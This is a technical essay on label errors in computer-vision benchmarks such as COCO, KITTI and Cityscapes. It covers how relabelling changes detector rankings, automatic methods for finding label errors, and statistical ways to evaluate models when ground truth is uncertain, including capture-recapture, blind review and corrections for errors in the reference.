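Penquitt and colleagues broke the work into small tasks for paid crowd workers:

1. For each image and each class, an annotator put a point on every object that might belong to the class, including doubtful ones. Two more annotators saw these points and added any that were missing.
2. Two annotators in turn drew or corrected a box around the object at each point.
3. At least 11 annotators looked at each box and chose a class or answered "can't solve". The class from step 1 appeared first, as a suggestion. Some boxes, including the most ambiguous, collected 22 votes or more.
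4. Experts removed duplicate boxes, and the team corrected the votes for bias towards the suggested class.

The first step accepts doubtful objects because later steps can reject a bad candidate but cannot recover an object that nobody marked. As a safeguard, experts also searched for missing objects after the second step. Annotators started from scratch except on the Cityscapes training images, where they saw the original boxes and only added to them.

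An object's soft label is the share of votes each class received. To compare the new labels with the original ones, the team kept only boxes in which one class had more than half of the probability.

### Bias towards a suggested class

The suggested class in step 3 could anchor the annotators, just as a computer's draft can. To measure the effect, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 different annotators classify 1,000 objects from each dataset, or from each group of classes in COCO, without a suggestion. They shuffled the objects so that annotators would not get used to clicking the same answer. Classifying an object without a suggestion took about twice as long. The table gives the average probability of the class that the original task had suggested.

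| | No suggestion | With a suggestion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The bias was strongest for kitchen objects, where a bowl seen from above can look like a cup, and it was absent in KITTI. The correction multiplies the suggested class's share by 0.3 for kitchen objects and by 0.5 for Pascal VOC, then rescales the shares to add up to one.

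With the Pascal VOC factor, the correction lowers the acceptance rate from 91% to 83% for an object that 10 of 11 people accept, and from 64% to 47% for one that 7 accept while the other four choose a different class. The second object would then fall below the 50% cut-off and lose its majority for the suggested class, if the team applied the cut-off after the correction, as its description implies. The correction brings the averages closer to the unbiased ones but does little for individual objects. The average distance between an object's soft label and its unbiased votes shrank by only 9% for kitchen objects and 7% for Pascal VOC.

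### How many objects were missing?

To estimate omission rates, experts searched 600 images from each benchmark, or all 500 validation images for Cityscapes, and counted every visible object.

| | Original objects | New objects | Change | Omitted before | Omitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
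| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

After three rounds of searching and an expert review, the new labels for COCO still lacked 2,037 valid objects that the original annotators had marked, about one in 18. COCO's omission rate fell to 3.6% after the team restored most of these.

Much of COCO's increase comes from crowded scenes. The number of labeled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, and books from 1,161 to 3,218. COCO's original annotators could mark a dense group as a single "crowd" region, whereas the new annotators boxed every member. Many of the added objects therefore reflect a different convention rather than objects the original annotators missed.

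COCO's two figures are also inconsistent. If the original labels had omitted 13.1% of the objects, complete labels would contain about 15% more objects, not 40%. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image in their sample, but the new labels average 10.3. Perhaps the experts counted crowds less thoroughly than the annotators did, though the paper does not explain the difference.

KITTI's increase needs the most careful interpretation. Its original annotators drew "don't care" areas around distant or cluttered parts of the street and deliberately labelled nothing inside them. These are ignore regions, like the disputed nodules in LUNA16. Penquitt and colleagues labelled these areas too, and 16,060 (71%) of the 22,710 boxes they list as missing from the original labels lie there. Without those boxes, KITTI's total would rise by about 19% instead of 60%.

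Most of the other missing objects are small. Outside the "don't care" areas, only 397, equal to 1% of the original number of labels, are at least 40 pixels tall and have a soft-label probability of at least 80%.

In an earlier study of KITTI, the number of missed pedestrians depended heavily on how an omission was defined. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images, where the original annotators had labelled 896. The original annotators had overlooked between 63 and 683 pedestrians, or 7% to 76% of the number they had labelled, depending on the minimum size, the required agreement and the treatment of "don't care" areas.

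### Do the rankings survive?

Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors against both the original and the new labels, keeping only new labels with a probability of at least 80%. Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT are open-vocabulary models, which detect objects named in a text prompt. The other three were trained on each benchmark's original labels. The table shows average precision in percent, with results for the original labels first.

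| | KITTI | COCO | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 → 39.4 | 56.9 → 52.1 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 → 24.4 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 69.6 → 65.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 → 9.6 | 28.7 → 28.6 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 52.8 → 49.2 |
| RT-DETR | 78.5 → 27.3 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 70.3 → 64.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.4 → 67.4 |
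| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 → 26.7 | 47.1 → 43.1 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 61.2 → 55.6 |

The scores on COCO fall because the new labels contain many small objects that the models miss. Grounding DINO's score for small objects drops from 40.1 to 28.0, while its score for large objects barely changes.

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable, and nine of the 60 model pairs across the four benchmarks change order. The most important exception is on KITTI, where Grounding DINO moves from a distant fourth place to first. It also moves from fourth to second on Cityscapes. Seven of the nine reversals are between an open-vocabulary model and one trained on the benchmark's own labels.

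The team attributes Grounding DINO's higher score on KITTI to added objects that it had already been detecting, and the other models' lower scores to overfitting. But added objects cannot explain all of Grounding DINO's gain, because its score for large objects rose from 36.2 to 67.5 even though the original annotators had overlooked few large objects.

Differences in how the two groups of annotators drew boxes probably contributed. On the old labels, RT-DETR's score at a strict IoU threshold of 0.75 was 91% of its score at 0.5, so its boxes fitted those labels closely. On the new labels, this ratio fell to 53%, while Grounding DINO's rose from 58% to 78%. The annotators may also have defined some classes differently, since the number of labelled trucks in the validation images nearly doubled.

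Retraining supports this explanation. When RT-DETR was trained on the new KITTI labels instead of the old ones, it scored 34.1 points higher on the new labels and 44.0 points lower on the old. The gain would put it back ahead of Grounding DINO. The KITTI result therefore reflects which model has learned the test's conventions more than which is better at finding cars. A factory that compares a model trained on its own labels with a general-purpose one is likely to have the same problem.

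Rankings can also change when annotators mainly correct outlines. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) refined the masks of COCO's validation images with SAM, a predecessor of SAM 3, and checked each one by eye. They also added missing objects, bringing the total to 40,689, compared with 51,487 boxes in the 2026 labels for the same photographs.

All fifty detectors that Singh and colleagues tested scored higher on the refined masks, by up to 7.7 points for the leading model. Models that predict masks directly from the whole image overtook models that first draw a box and then fill in a mask. The researchers attribute this to the whole-image models' sharper outlines, which had lowered their scores against COCO's coarse polygons. SAM's involvement in the refinement could also have contributed, because models whose outlines resemble SAM's would gain.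 But 1,056 of the added objects came from box-first models, which should have slightly helped models of that type.

### Comparing a model with the votes

Average precision treats every label as certain. Penquitt and colleagues propose a score called Average Similarity, which compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes.

For example, 11 annotators might be shown a vehicle in a street scene as a possible van. If seven accept "van" and four choose "car", the soft label, before any correction for bias, is 0.64 for van and 0.36 for car. With only 11 votes, this is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share who would say "van" runs from about 35% to 85%.

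The distance between the soft label q and the model's probabilities p is the total variation distance, and the similarity is one minus that distance:

similarity = 1 − ½ · Σ |p_c − q_c|

The sum runs over all classes c, including background. If the model gives the vehicle a 0.95 probability of being a van and 0.05 of being a car, both probabilities differ from the soft label by 0.31, so the similarity is 0.69. A less confident model that gives 0.60 and 0.40 has a similarity of 0.96. With an ordinary label of "van", both predictions would count as correct.

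To score a whole test set, an evaluator:

1. matches predicted boxes to labelled objects by IoU
2. calculates the similarity of each prediction, comparing unmatched predictions with a label that is 100% background
3. sorts the predictions from most to least certain, using the entropy of their probabilities
4. goes down the list, recording the recall and the average similarity so far
5. takes the area under the resulting curve and averages it over several IoU thresholds

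Suppose the test contains only this vehicle and a car that all 11 people recognise. At one IoU threshold, the confident model's predictions are:

| Prediction | Model's probabilities | Soft label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | car 0.98, van 0.02 | car 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Disputed vehicle | van 0.95, car 0.05 | van 0.64, car 0.36 | 0.69 |
| False alarm | background 0.70, car 0.30 | background 1.00 | 0.70 |

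After the first prediction, recall is 0.5 and the average similarity is 0.98. After the second, recall is 1 and the average is 0.83. The false alarm adds no recall, so the Average Similarity is the mean of 0.98 and 0.83, or 0.91. For the less confident model, the disputed vehicle ranks below the false alarm, but the score is higher, at 0.93. Average precision would be 1 for both models.

A model can raise its Average Similarity without detecting more objects. A box on empty road that the model classifies as background with 99% certainty has a similarity of 0.99, and its low entropy puts it near the top of the list. Adding seven such boxes would raise the confident model's score from 0.91 to 0.97.

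OWL-ViT's Average Similarity on Pascal VOC was 92% at an IoU of 0.5, but its many unmatched boxes, almost all close to pure background, seem to have raised the score. The probabilities for its matched detections had an average similarity of less than 50% to the votes. Anyone who uses the score should report the similarity of matched detections separately, as Penquitt and colleagues do.

### Searching for label errors automatically

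Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers have developed programs that point reviewers to the labels most likely to be wrong. The new labels made it possible to test these programs on real errors. In the simplest approach, reviewers look at every false alarm from a detector. Another approach keeps only the false alarms for which the detector's confidence is above a cut-off. The table shows the results with Grounding DINO. Precision is the share of proposals that point to a real label error, and recall is the share of label errors found.

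| | All alarms: precision | All alarms: recall | By confidence: precision | By confidence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 99.6% | 28% | 44% |
| COCO | 2.1% | 98.3% | 38% | 51% |
| KITTI | 1.8% | 100.0% | 57% | 62% |
| Pascal VOC | 0.4% | 100.0% | 37% | 54% |

Reviewing everything finds nearly every error, but at least 98% of the work is wasted. Confidence ranking finds far more errors for the same amount of work. Its figures are somewhat optimistic, because Penquitt and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 against the known errors, whereas someone cleaning a new dataset would have to guess the cut-off.

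Three more elaborate methods mostly did worse than plain confidence. One flags labels on which the detector has a high training loss, another gives priority to alarms from images that seem badly labelled overall, and MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether each detection is correct. MetaDetect did best on three of the benchmarks when only large, clear errors counted, and its lead was largest on KITTI.

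The choice of detector mattered more. With Cascade R-CNN, a weaker detector trained on the original labels, the best F1 on Pascal VOC fell from 44% to about 10%. On KITTI, reviewers who checked all of its false alarms would still have found only 62% of the errors. A detector trained on labels that omit small, distant people is likely to miss them too, so reviewers who check its false alarms won't find those omissions. In the earlier pedestrian study, the detectors missed up to 66% of the label errors for this reason.

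Low-quality reviews can add more errors than they remove. In that study, Penquitt and colleagues found that the cheapest review, which asked 11 people a single question ("Is the object a pedestrian?"), introduced several hundred more errors than the more careful procedures.

### Why most false alarms were real elsewhere

In the laser study, most of the false alarms were reportedly real defects, and the reviewers of the brain scans accepted about nine in ten false alarms as lesions of some kind. Here the share is 2% or less, mainly because of the cut-off.

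Grounding DINO kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.01. On COCO, the published precision and recall imply about 1.1 million false alarms in 5,000 photographs, or more than 200 per photograph. By contrast, the lung system had one false alarm for every four scans, and scientists discarded its obvious mistakes before the experts saw them.

A detector might make 100 false alarms at a strict cut-off, 50 of which are real objects missing from the labels. If lowering the cut-off adds 4,900 alarms and 50 of those are also real objects, the share of real objects falls from 50% to 2%, even though the labels have not changed and the search has found twice as many omissions. A claim that "most false alarms were real" therefore depends on the cut-off as much as on the labels, and means little without the number of alarms per image.

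The standard of proof also differed. The brain reviewers judged marks that someone had already outlined. On the benchmarks, an alarm counted as a label error only if it matched an object in the new labels, which the annotators had made without seeing the detector's output.

### Methods built for masks

*Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) introduced the first method for finding label errors in segmentation masks. The method splits the predicted mask into connected components and picks out those that match nothing in the ground truth. A second model then uses each component's shape and the network's uncertainty to estimate the probability that the component is correct. Only components with a high probability go to a reviewer, which again raises the share of proposals that are label errors. On four real datasets,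 that share was between 47.5% and 67.5%.

A year later, Lad and Mueller proposed a score for whole images. For each pixel, they take the probability s that the model gives to the annotated class. They then average these values with weights that strongly favour the lowest:

score = Σ s · w / Σ w, where w = exp((1 − s) / 0.1)

If s is 0.05 in a missed defect covering 1% of the image and 0.95 everywhere else, the ordinary average is 0.94, almost the same as for a clean image. The weighted score is 0.06, so the image goes to the top of the review list. This works only if the model detects the defect.

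Lad and Mueller tested the score on simulated street scenes into which they had inserted errors. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.89 for missing objects and about 0.5 for distorted outlines. For real photographs from Cityscapes, they gave examples of errors but no detection rate.

In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt and colleagues trained a network to find label errors. They deleted some labels, changed the class of others and added false ones, then gave the network the image, the altered labels and another model's prediction. They tested it on both artificial and real errors in Cityscapes.

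| | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to find | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 | 323 |
| Proposals that matched no error | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| Precision | 40% | 7% |
| Recall | 96% | 70% |
| Average precision | 61.7% | 5.5% |

Precision fell sharply, mainly because there were far fewer errors to find while the number of wrong proposals hardly changed. Even if the network had found 96% of the real errors, its precision would have been only about 9%. The drop in recall from 96% to 70% is better evidence that real errors are harder to spot than artificial ones.

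The precision and recall figures for real errors are both uncertain, because the list of 459 errors came from reviewing proposals made by this method and by Rottmann and Reese's. The list omits errors that neither method proposed, which makes recall look too high. Proposals that were real errors but that the reviewers did not check are counted as wrong, which makes precision look too low. The 2026 relabelling found 1,242 missing objects in the same 500 validation images. Some of these are single bicycles within a labelled group, which a class mask would not show as missing, but the list of 459 was probably still far from complete.

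On four other datasets, between 6% (ADE20K) and 41% (COCO) of the network's confident proposals were real label errors. ADE20K's 150 classes made the proposals hard to review.

Researchers still test such methods on artificial errors. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training of deep learning-based echocardiography* (2026) describes a method that finds faulty heart ultrasound labels by measuring how much a model's gradients vary during training. The researchers damaged 25% of the labels. For incomplete masks, the method caught 86% of the damaged labels and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones, so about three in four flagged labels were faulty. If only 1% of the labels were faulty and these rates stayed the same, fewer than one in ten flagged labels would be real errors.

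## How to score a model when the labels are uncertain

Each remedy so far deals with some label faults and leaves others. Re-reading only a model's disagreements with its annotators, known as discrepancy analysis, cannot reveal a defect that nobody marked. Merging annotators' maps by vote or with STAPLE hides their disputes, and a distance tolerance only forgives misplaced outlines. An evaluator can combine several checks instead:

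1. Have two people label a sample of the test images independently, and estimate how many defects both missed.
2. Pool the false alarms of all the models, mix them with control marks, and have experts judge them blind.
3. Sort the marks into certain defects, disputed defects and background, and score the models in three ways.
4. Report the range of scores and whether the ranking of the models survives it.

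The evidence for these steps comes from several fields, including wildlife surveys and software inspection. None of the studies above carried out all four.

### Estimating what both annotators missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch is marked. This method, capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of defects in a set of images that two people have searched.

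Suppose annotator 1 marks 80 defects, annotator 2 marks 75, and 60 of these are the same. Annotator 2 has found 60 of annotator 1's 80 defects, or 75%. If annotator 2 found 75% of all the defects too, the total is 100:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m = 80 × 75 / 60 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two annotators' defect counts, and m is the number of defects they both marked. The combined list has 80 + 75 − 60 = 95 defects, so about 5 are missing from both annotators' lists.

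Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate for cases where both people try to find everything:

missed = (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m

This gives an estimate of 5.6 missed defects, and the companion formula gives a standard deviation of 3.1. With ten times as many defects in the same proportions, the estimate is 51 missed defects with a standard deviation of 9, so the standard deviation falls from about 3% of all defects to about 1%. The sample should therefore contain several hundred defects if possible.

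The added 1s also matter when one annotator finds nothing new, because the simple formula then implies that nothing is missing. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge*, which describes a count of a buffalo herd from video, estimated one reviewer's detection rate at 1.0 because a second reviewer found no animals that the first had missed in four clips. Four clips are too few to establish that the first reviewer never misses an animal.

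*Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers* (Hodgson, Kelly and Peel, 2023) used a similar design to count dugongs, a sea mammal. Three reviewers divided the drone photographs among themselves, but all three checked a shared set of 3,490. The researchers used this set to estimate each reviewer's chance of spotting a visible group of dugongs.

### When both annotators overlook faint defects

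The formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. The next example again has 100 real defects, but 30 are faint, and both annotators find few of those.

| | Clear | Faint | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Marked by annotator 1 | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Marked by annotator 2 | 67 | 8 | 75 |
| Marked by both | 65 | 3 | 68 |
| Estimated total | 70 | 32 | 88 |

The annotators' totals are the same as before, but they now have 68 defects in common, so the estimated number of defects falls to 88. Their combined list has 87, so the evaluator would conclude that one defect is missing, when in fact 13 are missing.

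Separate estimates for clear and faint defects add up to 102, much closer to the true total. An evaluator can group the marked defects by contrast or size. However, the estimate for the faint group depends on only three defects that both annotators marked, and its standard deviation is about 20. Grouping also can't account for defects that neither annotator could see. Webster and Kemp therefore suggest treating the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find.

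Experience in software inspection supports this caution. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the first use of capture-recapture in that field to 1992. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low.

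An estimate can also have a narrow margin of error and still be wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, and checked the estimates against a complete record. When records went missing at random, the 95% interval contained the true number in 95% of trials. When actions missing from one log were a fifth more likely to be missing from the others, that share fell to 19%, although the intervals were barely wider.

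Losing 12 consecutive records together reduced the figure to 56%. A tired or hurried annotator may similarly miss several defects in one image. For the logs, an interval based on the variation between work sessions restored the figure to 95% but was 2.5 to 3 times as wide. For defects, an evaluator could base the interval on the variation between images.

### False marks and failed matches

Capture-recapture can also overestimate the total. If 8 of annotator 1's 80 marks are shadows that annotator 2 correctly left blank, only 72 are real, and the estimate should be 72 × 75 / 60 = 90, not 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, gives the general rule that when a list is compared with a complete and correct one, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the first list's precision.

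The annotators should label separately, then agree on which marks are real before anyone calculates the total. If they cannot agree on some marks, the evaluator can calculate the total with and without those marks.

Like false marks, a strict matching rule inflates the estimate. If the rule rejects 10 of the 60 shared defects because the outlines differ, the estimate rises from 100 to 120. Thin cracks need a distance tolerance here too.

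The evaluator also has to keep each inspector's marks, because the formula needs the number of defects that the inspectors found in common. When inspectors have recorded only their totals, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers an alternative, but according to the paper, estimates should be less precise without the joint detections.

This first step shows roughly how many defects are missing from the labels, but not where they are. If a model found 80 of the 95 recorded defects, its measured recall is 0.84. With five unrecorded defects, its true recall is between 0.80 and 0.85, depending on how many of the five it found. Any it found were counted as false alarms.

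### Judging the false alarms blind

The next step is to pool the false alarms of every model in the comparison, since re-checking only one model's false alarms could give it an advantage. Reviewers should see the marks in random order, all outlined in the same style, without knowing where each one came from. The pool should also include some of the models' hits, because annotators may have marked sound material as a defect.

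Control marks show how far to trust the verdicts. Suppose reviewers accept 22 of 40 false alarms as real defects. They also accept 90% of a set of known defects and 20% of a set of look-alikes, such as scratches-like reflections on parts that a physical test has cleared. If x of the false alarms are real:

0.9x + 0.2(40 − x) = 22

The solution is x = 20. This estimate is reliable only if the look-alikes are about as convincing as the false alarms. If the evaluator used blank background instead of look-alikes and the reviewers accepted only 2% of it, the same calculation would give 24 real defects.

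Reviewing unmarked areas helps estimate recall, because a pool made from marks cannot contain a defect that every annotator and every model missed. If reviewers search a random sample of these areas, the evaluator can scale up the number of defects they find to estimate the total in all unmarked areas.

Suppose the corrected ground truth has 95 defects, and a search of a random fifth of the unmarked area finds one more. The best estimate is that the labels are missing five defects, with a 95% interval from 1 to about 25. A model that found 80 of the 95 would then have an estimated recall of 0.80 (80 of 100), with an interval from 0.67 to 0.83. When hidden defects are rare, a precise estimate requires searching a large part of the unmarked area.

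Ranking the models by recall is easier because the hidden defects don't change the order. No model marked these areas, so every model missed all the defects in them, and counting those defects lowers every recall by the same proportion.

Searching unlabeled areas for missed objects is also harder than checking existing labels, as Penquitt and colleagues note in their 2025 study of pedestrians. In that study, an audit of 200 random images found a person almost completely hidden by a car. To check the completeness of their 2026 labels, Penquitt and colleagues had three experts each search a different set of images. If two of the experts had searched some of the same images, the team could have used capture-recapture to estimate how many objects the experts missed.

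Blind review can add defects that the labels missed, provided at least one model detected them, and can remove some labeled defects that don't exist. It does not settle disputes, and it corrects outlines only if the reviewers redraw them.

### Comparing two models by their disagreements

When the aim is only to compare a new model with an old one, experts can skip the cases on which the models agree. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) tested this in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, using two models that check heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Experts judged only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the models disagreed, which saved 93% of the work.

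The calculation starts from the old model's known sensitivity, or recall:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (h_new − h_old) / P

Here h_new is the number of true cases that only the new model detected, h_old is the number that only the old model detected, and P is the total number of true cases. A similar formula gives specificity, the share of healthy recordings that a model classifies as healthy.

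Musgrove and colleagues took the old model's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of recordings with the irregular rhythm, from an earlier study and had to assume these values still held. If the share has changed, or experts have become stricter, the results will be wrong. In simulations, the confidence intervals became much less reliable when the true share was higher than assumed.

The method gave the new model a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 87.5%. In a separate set of 1,372 recordings, all judged by experts, the figures were 99.1% and 88.9%.

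The new model's specificity was 87.5% by the discordant-pair method and 88.9% in a second, fully labelled set, but this match is weaker support for the method than it seems. Musgrove and colleagues had assumed that the old model's specificity was 72.7%, whereas in the second set it was 81.4%. The improvement in specificity was therefore 14.8 percentage points by the discordant-pair method and only 7.5 points with full labelling. The method may still have been right about the first set, because the two sets came from different patients.

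For defects, the most useful part of the method requires no assumed error rates. Experts judge the marks that only one of the two models made and count how many of each model's are real defects. If the new model has more real defects and fewer false alarms among these marks, it is better regardless of which shared marks are real. If it has more of both, the choice depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. The comparison does not measure how many defects both models missed.

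### Scoring disputed defects three ways

The evaluator can use the reviewers' verdicts to sort marks into certain defects, disputed defects and background. With five reviewers, for example, a mark could count as a certain defect if at least four accept it, as background if at most one does, and as disputed otherwise. The evaluator should set these limits before seeing the models' scores.

Suppose there are 70 certain and 20 disputed defects. Model F finds 60 certain and 12 disputed defects, and marks 8 areas of background as defects.

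| Disputed defects count as | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Defects | 72 | 8 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Ignore regions | 60 | 8 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Ignoring the disputed defects gives a higher F1 than either of the other two rules because it removes the cases on which the model is most likely to lose points. It also lets a model mark every disputed spot without a penalty, so a factory that would have to reject all the parts marked this way should not rely on this score alone.

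To ignore a disputed defect, the evaluator also has to leave out any detection at that spot. Otherwise the detection counts as a false positive, which is the same as applying the rule in the first row of the table. Soft labels are another option, but they need enough reviewers to estimate the share who accept each mark.

### Outlines with two levels of confidence

Annotators can also record their uncertainty about an outline. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, and the edges of early tumours in it are hard to see. In *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia*, Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025) had two experts independently outline two areas for each lesion, one where abnormal tissue was more likely and one where it was less likely.

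For an earlier version of their model, the team merged these outlines into a single mask. They counted a pixel as abnormal if either expert placed it in the higher-likelihood area, or if both placed it in the lower-likelihood area.

The new version kept the outlines' different levels of certainty during training. The Dice score rose from 0.48 to 0.66, but the team had also changed the architecture and the training images, so it is unclear how much the graded outlines contributed. The team scored both versions' masks against a consensus of two experts, which leaves out much of the information in the graded outlines.

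An evaluator could compute the same three scores from the outlines as for disputed defects. Suppose a lesion has a core of 1,000 pixels that are clearly lesion and a rim of 600 that are doubtful. A model marks the whole core, 300 pixels of the rim and 100 pixels outside the lesion and its rim. Its Dice score is 0.83 if the rim counts as background, 0.87 if the rim counts as lesion, and 0.95 if the evaluator ignores the rim.

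Graded outlines help with boundaries, but not with lesions that the expert overlooks. Jong and colleagues used tissue samples to determine whether a lesion was abnormal, so that label did not depend on the image alone. They scored outlines only on high-quality images because they considered expert outlines on poorer ones unreliable.

### Does the ranking survive?

Comparing model F with a more cautious model, G, shows why the range matters. Model G finds 58 of the 70 certain defects and 3 of the 20 disputed ones, and it makes 4 marks on background.

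| Disputed defects count as | F1 of model F | F1 of model G |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Defects | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ignore regions | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Model G scores higher under two of the rules, but counting the rules each model wins is not a sensible way to choose between them. It is more useful to find where the ranking changes. If each model's detections are spread evenly over the disputed marks, F overtakes G when 10 of the 20 marks count as defects. An engineer can then ask whether the factory should reject at least half of the parts with such marks, which is easier to answer than which F1 score to trust.

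A full report would give each model's lowest and highest scores, the estimated number of defects that nobody marked, and any pairs of models whose ranking changes. Unmarked defects can also change the ranking by F1. They lower every model's recall by the same proportion, but F1 also depends on how many regions a model marks. As the estimate of unmarked defects rises, a model with more hits and more false alarms therefore improves relative to one with fewer of both.

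The range of scores covers only the uncertainty that the evaluator has examined. If all the reviewers share a mistaken idea of what a defect looks like, every score in the range may be wrong.

### Correcting for known errors in the reference

If the error rates of the ground truth are known, an evaluator can correct for them directly. Suppose annotators recognise a share s of true defects and correctly pass a share c of sound items. In a group of n items, they label x as defective. The number that are really defective is:

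T = [x − (1 − c) · n] / (s + c − 1)

The evaluator applies the formula once to the items the model flagged and once to those it passed. The model's corrected sensitivity is the first result divided by the sum of both results.

Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, applied this correction to a program that looks for strokes on CT scans. Two radiologists determined the diagnosis, using later scans and the patient's progress where available. By this standard, 119 of the 121 scans the program flagged showed a stroke, as did 82 of the 1,298 it did not flag. Its measured sensitivity was therefore 119 out of 201, or 59.2%.

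If the diagnoses have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 97%, the formula gives 120.2 true strokes among the flagged scans and 44.9 among the rest, so the program's sensitivity rises to 72.8%. If the diagnoses' specificity is 99.9% instead, the program's sensitivity is 59.6%.

Halil and colleagues tried nine combinations of error rates, and six gave impossible results. If the diagnoses had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99%, for example, the 121 flagged scans would include almost 123 strokes. They conclude that the sensitivity of the diagnoses must have been above about 98.3%.

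That conclusion depends on the formula's main assumption, that the program and the diagnoses make independent errors. An impossible result shows only that at least one assumption is false, and it could be this one. The program and the diagnoses both relied at least partly on the same scans, so they may have missed the same faint strokes. If both missed another 20 strokes, the program's sensitivity would be 119 out of 221, or 54%, and the correction would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

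Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe two methods that try to avoid assuming exact error rates. One is a correction that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value. The other uses latent class models to estimate the error rates of several tests from the pattern of agreement between them, much as STAPLE does for annotators. Latent class models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data well and still give different sensitivity estimates, so a good fit doesn't show that a correction is right.

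The formula suits verdicts on whole images or parts because the items that the model passed can be counted. A mask has no natural unit for counting the areas that the model passed. If an evaluator divides the images into tiles, a specificity of 99% implies about 10 wrongly labelled tiles among 1,000 defect-free ones, but about 100 among 10,000 smaller ones. The evaluator would therefore have to measure specificity again for each tile size. Counting pixels instead would treat thousands of neighbouring pixels as independent decisions.

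Precision is easier to correct than recall, because a model's marks can be counted. The estimate of 20 real defects among 40 marks counted as false alarms came from the same formula, with s = 0.9 and c = 0.8. The evaluator still needs the random search to correct recall.

### Costs, and when one label is enough

Suppose a test set has 500 images and each takes five minutes to label. Labelling them all once takes about 42 hours. Labelling 100 of them a second time adds about 8 hours. If three reviewers each spend 20 seconds per mark on 600 pooled marks, that adds 10 hours, and searching unmarked areas equivalent to 50 full images adds about 4. Together, these steps would increase the labelling time by about half, which is much less than labelling every image twice and reviewing the labels would add.

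Having one person work more slowly can sometimes help as much as adding a second person. In *Unmanned Aerial Survey of Elephants*, four people counted the same 34 elephants in aerial photographs.

| Time taken | Elephants missed |
|---|---|
| 76 minutes | 11 |
| 91 minutes | 5 |
| 108 minutes | 1 |
| 118 minutes | 3 |

The two slowest readers missed the fewest elephants, but with four readers and 34 elephants, this may be a coincidence. The survey reports that single readers missed 14.7% of the elephants on average and pairs missed 7.8%. A pair that combines its sightings cannot miss more than its better member, which would put the average for pairs at 6.9% or less. The survey must therefore have combined the counts in some other way.

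For training images, it is often better to spend the budget on one label per image. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that when annotators are good enough, labelling many examples once produces a better classifier than labelling fewer examples several times. This does not carry over directly to test images, because defects that annotators all miss distort the scores however large the test set is.

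Carefully labelling each test image once can be enough if the double-labelled sample shows few omissions and few disputes. If two annotators mark 95 and 96 defects, with 92 in common, the estimated total is 99, so each annotator missed only three or four. A model that makes about 100 marks and is scored against one annotator's labels could then lose at most about four points of precision for detecting defects that the annotator missed. If the leading model is 15 points ahead, labelling the remaining images again is unlikely to change which model is chosen. If it is two points ahead, the money is better spent on reviewing the marks on which the two models disagree.

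When a physical test can determine whether a defect is real, as with tissue samples or a reference power meter, testing a few disputed cases may be more useful than collecting more opinions on the same images.
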